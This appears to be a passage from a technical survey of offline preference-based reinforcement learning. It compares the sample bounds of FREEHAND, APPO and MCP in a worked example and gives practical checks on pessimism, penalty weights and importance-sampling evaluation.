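The bounds for FREEHAND, APPO and MCP give explicit amounts of labelled and unlabelled data, so we can compare them using the same numbers. In this example, episodes have $H=10$ steps with four actions. Returns lie between 0 and 1 ($R=1$), which makes $\kappa$ about 5.1, and the permitted loss is $\varepsilon=0.1$. The logarithmic term is 20 for each class of single-step candidate functions, and therefore 200 for a class of trajectory rewards built from ten such steps.

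For coverage, let $C_{TR}=10$ and $C_P=3$. The first would hold, for instance, if the target policy were 26% more likely than the reference policy to choose each of its ten actions. The second is close to its ceiling, because $C_P^2$ cannot exceed $C_{TR}$. Leaving out numerical constants, the bounds give these counts:

| | FREEHAND-transition | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | $5\times10^6$ to $5\times10^7$ | $5\times10^7$ | $5\times10^7$ |
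| Unlabelled pairs, as published | $1.8\times10^6$ | $2.8\times10^{10}$ | $2\times10^5\,(3+M_P)^2$ |
| Unlabelled pairs, corrected | $1.8\times10^6$ | $2.8\times10^{12}$ | $2\times10^6$ to $2\times10^7$ |
| Growth of the unlabelled count when $\varepsilon$ halves | 4 times | 16 times | 4 times |

Kang and Oh attribute the higher of the two label counts to FREEHAND, and it equals APPO's count. The lower count follows from the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, which has $C_r^2$, at most 10 here, in place of $C_{TR}^2=100$. The corrected row adds the missing coverage factor to APPO's bound. For MCP, it uses the bound from the repaired proof, which no longer contains $M_P$.

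MCP's corrected count is a range because Wang and Zhou define $C_P$ differently from Zhan and colleagues. If FREEHAND's coefficient is 3, MCP's can be from 3 to 10 in this problem. Using the same $C_P$ in both formulas therefore favors MCP.

The published bounds give APPO an unlabelled count about 15,400 times FREEHAND's. The different powers of $\varepsilon$ account for only a factor of 100. The remaining factor of 154 is $H^3\ln4/C_P^2$, which comes mostly from the horizon. Jiang and Xie warn against reporting only the dependence on $\varepsilon$ and treating everything else as constant, because in reinforcement learning the "constants" can be exponential in the horizon. Here they are only polynomial, but they still contribute more to the gap than $\varepsilon$ does.

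These numbers are worst-case upper bounds with unknown constants, so they don't predict how much data a real system needs. In the robot-arm experiments, APPO learned some tasks well from 500 labels, although those labels were free of noise. The ratios between the bounds are also unreliable, because one proof may be looser than another. For example, if the problem has ten states, counting APPO's possible policies directly instead of counting sequences of value functions lowers the published bound from $2.8\times10^{10}$ to about $2.3\times10^7$ without changing the algorithm.

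### Where the ranking changes

With the published formulas, FREEHAND's unlabelled count overtakes APPO's once $C_P$ exceeds

$$\frac{R\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal A|}}{\varepsilon}\approx 370.$$

Kang and Oh's statement that FREEHAND has the tighter bound on unlabelled data holds at every level of coverage once the missing factor of $C_{TR}^2$ is restored to APPO's bound. The published bounds cross at a $C_P$ of 370 only because APPO's omits this factor, and a $C_P$ that large requires a $C_{TR}$ of at least 137,000. Even if a better proof reduced the factor to $C_{TR}$, APPO's count would still be more than 100,000 times FREEHAND's at every level of coverage.

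Changing the accuracy doesn't reverse the order either. Even at $\varepsilon=1$, where the guarantee is trivial because the loss in this problem can't exceed 1, APPO's published count is 154 times FREEHAND's.

MCP's published count is lower than APPO's as long as $M_P$ is under about 370. MCP's first policy takes each of the four actions a quarter of the time, so $M_P$ can easily exceed that limit. This can happen if one action makes up less than about one in 1,500 of the recorded choices at some step. With the corrected bounds, MCP needs far less unlabelled data than APPO at any level of coverage.

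The crossover between labelled and unlabelled data is more useful. In the worked problem, FREEHAND's label count exceeds its unlabelled count. Because labelled pairs also contain transitions, FREEHAND would need no extra logs. APPO needs about 530 unlabelled pairs for each labelled one, or 53,000 after the correction.

This depends on how decisive the labels are at the extremes, which $R$ measures. If $R$ grows while the permitted loss stays at a tenth of $R$, the label counts rise because of $\kappa^2$, but the unlabelled counts don't change. APPO's label count passes its published unlabelled count at $R\approx6.7$ and its corrected count at $R\approx9.3$. Above that, the labelled pairs alone contain enough transitions for either algorithm, so under these bounds the number of labels is the binding constraint for both and the trade-off between unlabelled data and computation no longer matters.

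### What each kind of data costs

A designer can trade off labels, logged trajectories and computation. APPO and DR-PO both save computation, but APPO uses more logged trajectories to do so, while DR-PO, which has no explicit pessimism, uses more labels. APPO is therefore the better choice when labels are scarce and logged trajectories are plentiful.

Recommendation systems produce logs in normal operation, so they can collect more data by waiting. If one week of logs is enough for a loss of 0.2, the bounds imply that a loss of 0.1 takes 4 weeks with FREEHAND or MCP and 16 weeks with APPO. The extra 12 weeks may well be acceptable if the alternative is an optimisation that nobody can carry out reliably. A hospital that needed five years of records for a loss of 0.2 would need 20 years with FREEHAND or MCP and 80 with APPO to reach 0.1.

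Comparing prices leads to the same conclusion. If a person takes a minute to compare two trajectories and earns $30 an hour, a label costs 50 cents. At 530 unlabelled pairs per label, the unlabelled pairs cost less in total than the labels only if each pair costs under a tenth of a cent. A stored web session may cost that little, but a minute of robot time or a course of medical treatment does not. With the corrected ratio, the limit is a hundred times lower.

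Simulation can help with robots if the simulator is accurate. It usually can't help with patients, customers and students because, as Jiang and Xie point out, accurate simulators of human psychology and biology are hard to build. In those fields, extra computing time is easier to get than extra data, so it makes sense to attempt the harder optimisation of MCP or a practical version of FREEHAND, and to put effort into checking whether it worked.

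More data doesn't always reduce computation, either. APPO needs about 14,000 rounds in the worked problem. When the states form a table, each round solves a linear program with one auxiliary variable per unlabelled pair, so the published bound implies programs with 28 billion such variables. The running time is polynomial, but programs this large are impractical. Using random subsets of the data reduces the computation per round but only approximates the minimum.

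Improving coverage can help more than adding either kind of data. Reducing $C_{TR}$ from 10 to 5 divides APPO's label count by four, the same reduction as accepting twice the loss. A team that controls its own logging can sometimes improve coverage. According to Jiang and Xie, operators of one-step decision systems often add a little randomness to their choices so that the logs remain useful for evaluating other policies. This gives some users a worse action, which may be unacceptable in medicine.

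### The order of choices

A designer needs to check coverage before choosing an algorithm, because no algorithm in this family can make up for missing coverage. If coverage, which Steier calls the gatekeeper of offline learning, is poor, Steier recommends estimating an interval for the value of policies instead of trying to improve on them, and delaying deployment until more data arrive. If coverage is adequate, the designer can work through five questions, and an early answer may make later questions unnecessary.

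If the transitions are known, as when a language model writes alone or a trustworthy simulator is available, the algorithm does not need logs to learn the dynamics, and most of the comparison above is irrelevant. APPO-rollout or χPO is then a better starting point than APPO. Whether the transitions count as known is less clear in mixed cases, such as conversations that depend on a user's replies.

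The choice of algorithm depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is linear in known features, the transitions are known and there are few states, the method of Zhu and colleagues solves a concave problem without weakening its sample bound. If the reward is a sum over steps, APPO and MCP apply, and per-step coverage may be enough. If the reward depends arbitrarily on the whole trajectory, FREEHAND is the only one of the three algorithms in the table whose guarantee covers it, and planning is hard even when the reward is known.

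Ren and Xie identify some cases between a sum and an arbitrary reward. They consider outcomes computed backwards from the last step by combining each step's reward with the outcome of the remaining steps. Under further conditions, the amount of data needed stays polynomial if two coefficients are moderate. One measures how well the final outcomes reveal each step's reward, and the other measures how much of that information a one-step look-ahead preserves.

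When those coefficients are large, changing the feedback can be better than changing the algorithm. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one correct and one incorrect action, and a trajectory succeeds only if all 20 actions are correct. Random behaviour succeeds about once in a million attempts, so labels for whole trajectories almost never carry information. Labelling success at each step instead would reveal every correct action from a single trajectory.

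The gain is smaller for sums. Ren and Xie prove that learning from one numerical score per trajectory can take on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories when each step has a reward of up to 1. They compare this with a known lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for data that include every step's reward. The dynamics in their example are in effect known and deterministic, so the extra factor of $H$ comes from compressing all the rewards into one number.

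**Can the objective include a penalty for leaving the reference policy?** If staying close to the reference is part of the goal, greedy sampling needs no pessimism and very little optimisation. If the penalty is only there to help maximise reward, the χ² penalty is safer, because the guarantees for a weak KL penalty have constants that grow exponentially. These guarantees treat a complete response as one action, so a problem with unknown transitions still needs one of the other methods.

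The choice of algorithm depends on which data are scarce. If labels are scarce but a person can still answer questions, Sim-OPRL can choose comparisons that recorded behaviour would rarely provide. If the labels are fixed and logs are plentiful, APPO is a reasonable choice. If logs are scarce too, MCP's bound is more favourable, provided someone can carry out its inner minimisation.

The choice of algorithm depends partly on which optimisation steps can be trusted. Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood is a standard task. APPO adds a sequence of minimisations over value functions, MCP adds a harder search over transition models, and FREEHAND-transition also requires finding the best policy against the worst case. Using a method with harder optimisation makes sense only when a shortage of data requires it.

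Ren and Xie's OPAC is another candidate for sums of rewards in a table. In each round, it chooses a value function and a reward together to minimise the policy's estimated advantage over the reference policy, plus a penalty for violating the Bellman equation and another for fitting the labels badly. In a table, the first penalty is a sum of squares of linear expressions and the second is a logistic loss, so each round is a convex problem. The completeness assumption holds automatically, and the data requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ with per-step coverage.

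OPAC is missing from the table above because its theorem does not specify the constants for the preference curve, and rescaling the returns from $H$ to 1 changes them. The theorem also omits the logarithm of the size of the policy class. That logarithm is moderate in the tabular case, but with general value functions it may be proportional to the number of rounds if the class contains every policy the updates could produce. This is how the fourth power in APPO's bound arose. With neural networks, OPAC's printed $1/\varepsilon^2$ is therefore less of an advantage over APPO than it seems.

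### Checking for lost pessimism

If the inner minimisation stops too early, the program still returns a policy and a worst-case value, but the value may be too high. Suppose policy A has a true worst-case advantage of −0.1, but the solver stops at a model under which the advantage is 0.3. Policy B has a worst case of 0.2, which the solver finds. The program then chooses A. The outer maximisation favours policies for which the search failed, so these errors don't average out across policies.

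The simplest check is to freeze one policy and repeat the inner minimisation from several starting points. If one run ends at 0.30 and another at 0.12, the first overestimated the worst-case value by at least 0.18, which is more than the permitted loss in the worked problem. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they may all have missed the same minimum. Starting every run from the maximum likelihood models makes this shared error more likely, so a designer should deliberately vary the starting points.

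The runs can come from different solvers, because any reward and transition model that the penalty or confidence set permits is a valid test. If a separately trained model gives a lower objective value than the reported minimum, the search has failed. One can also test the whole procedure on artificial data by picking a reward and a transition model, generating trajectories and labels from them, and running the algorithm. The proofs for APPO and MCP require the solver's choice to score no higher than the truth, which can be checked here because the truth is known. For a small table, an exact linear program can check APPO's gradient method directly.

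The penalty weight needs its own test. In the theoretical form of APPO, a weight near zero makes the algorithm copy the reference policy, and a very large one makes it rely on the fitted models. A designer should run the algorithm at several weights between these extremes and see where the policy starts choosing actions that are rare in the data. If the resulting policy changes sharply within a narrow range, its quality depends on a parameter that nobody knows how to set. Kang and Oh report that APPO learned successfully over a wide range of weights, and note that it has one such parameter while IQL-based methods have at least two. For MCP, the designer has to vary the reward and transition weights separately.

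Choosing among these policies is harder than in supervised learning, where a held-out dataset gives a reliable error rate for any candidate. An offline learner has held-out trajectories from the reference policy, not from the new one. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each recorded trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\mu(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

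The average of $(w(\tau)-1)\,\hat r(\tau)$ over held-out trajectories then estimates the policy's advantage over the reference policy under the fitted reward. This estimate uses no transition model, so it can expose errors in one. It can't expose errors in $\hat r$, but repeating it with other rewards that fit the labels almost as well gives some idea of how much those errors matter.

Jiang and Xie show that the number of trajectories this needs is proportional to the largest weight. With weights of at most 10, as for the target policy in the worked problem, about 3,000 trajectories give an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence, up to a constant. If the logging policy chooses among the four actions at random and the new policy always picks a particular one, the weight can reach $4^{10}$, or about a million, and the number of trajectories rises to about 300 million. Very large weights are also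 a warning sign that the policy has moved to behaviour the data hardly cover.

The last check is to vary the size of each dataset separately, which also shows what to collect next. Suppose the average return falls by 0.04 with a quarter of the labels and all the unlabelled trajectories, and by 0.20 with all the labels and a quarter of the trajectories. If each error shrinks with the square root of the data, quartering a dataset doubles its share of the loss. Labels then account for about 0.04 of the current loss and trajectories for about 0.20. Unlimited labels would therefore gain at most about 0.04, while four times as many trajectories would halve their share and gain about 0.10.

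A third size helps distinguish the two rates. If the error from unlabelled data shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, the fall in return from $N/4$ to $N/16$ trajectories should be twice the fall from $N$ to $N/4$. If it shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, as in APPO's bound, the second fall should be only about 1.4 times the first. Random variation between training runs can easily hide that difference, so the test needs many runs at each size and must measure the return instead of the success rate.
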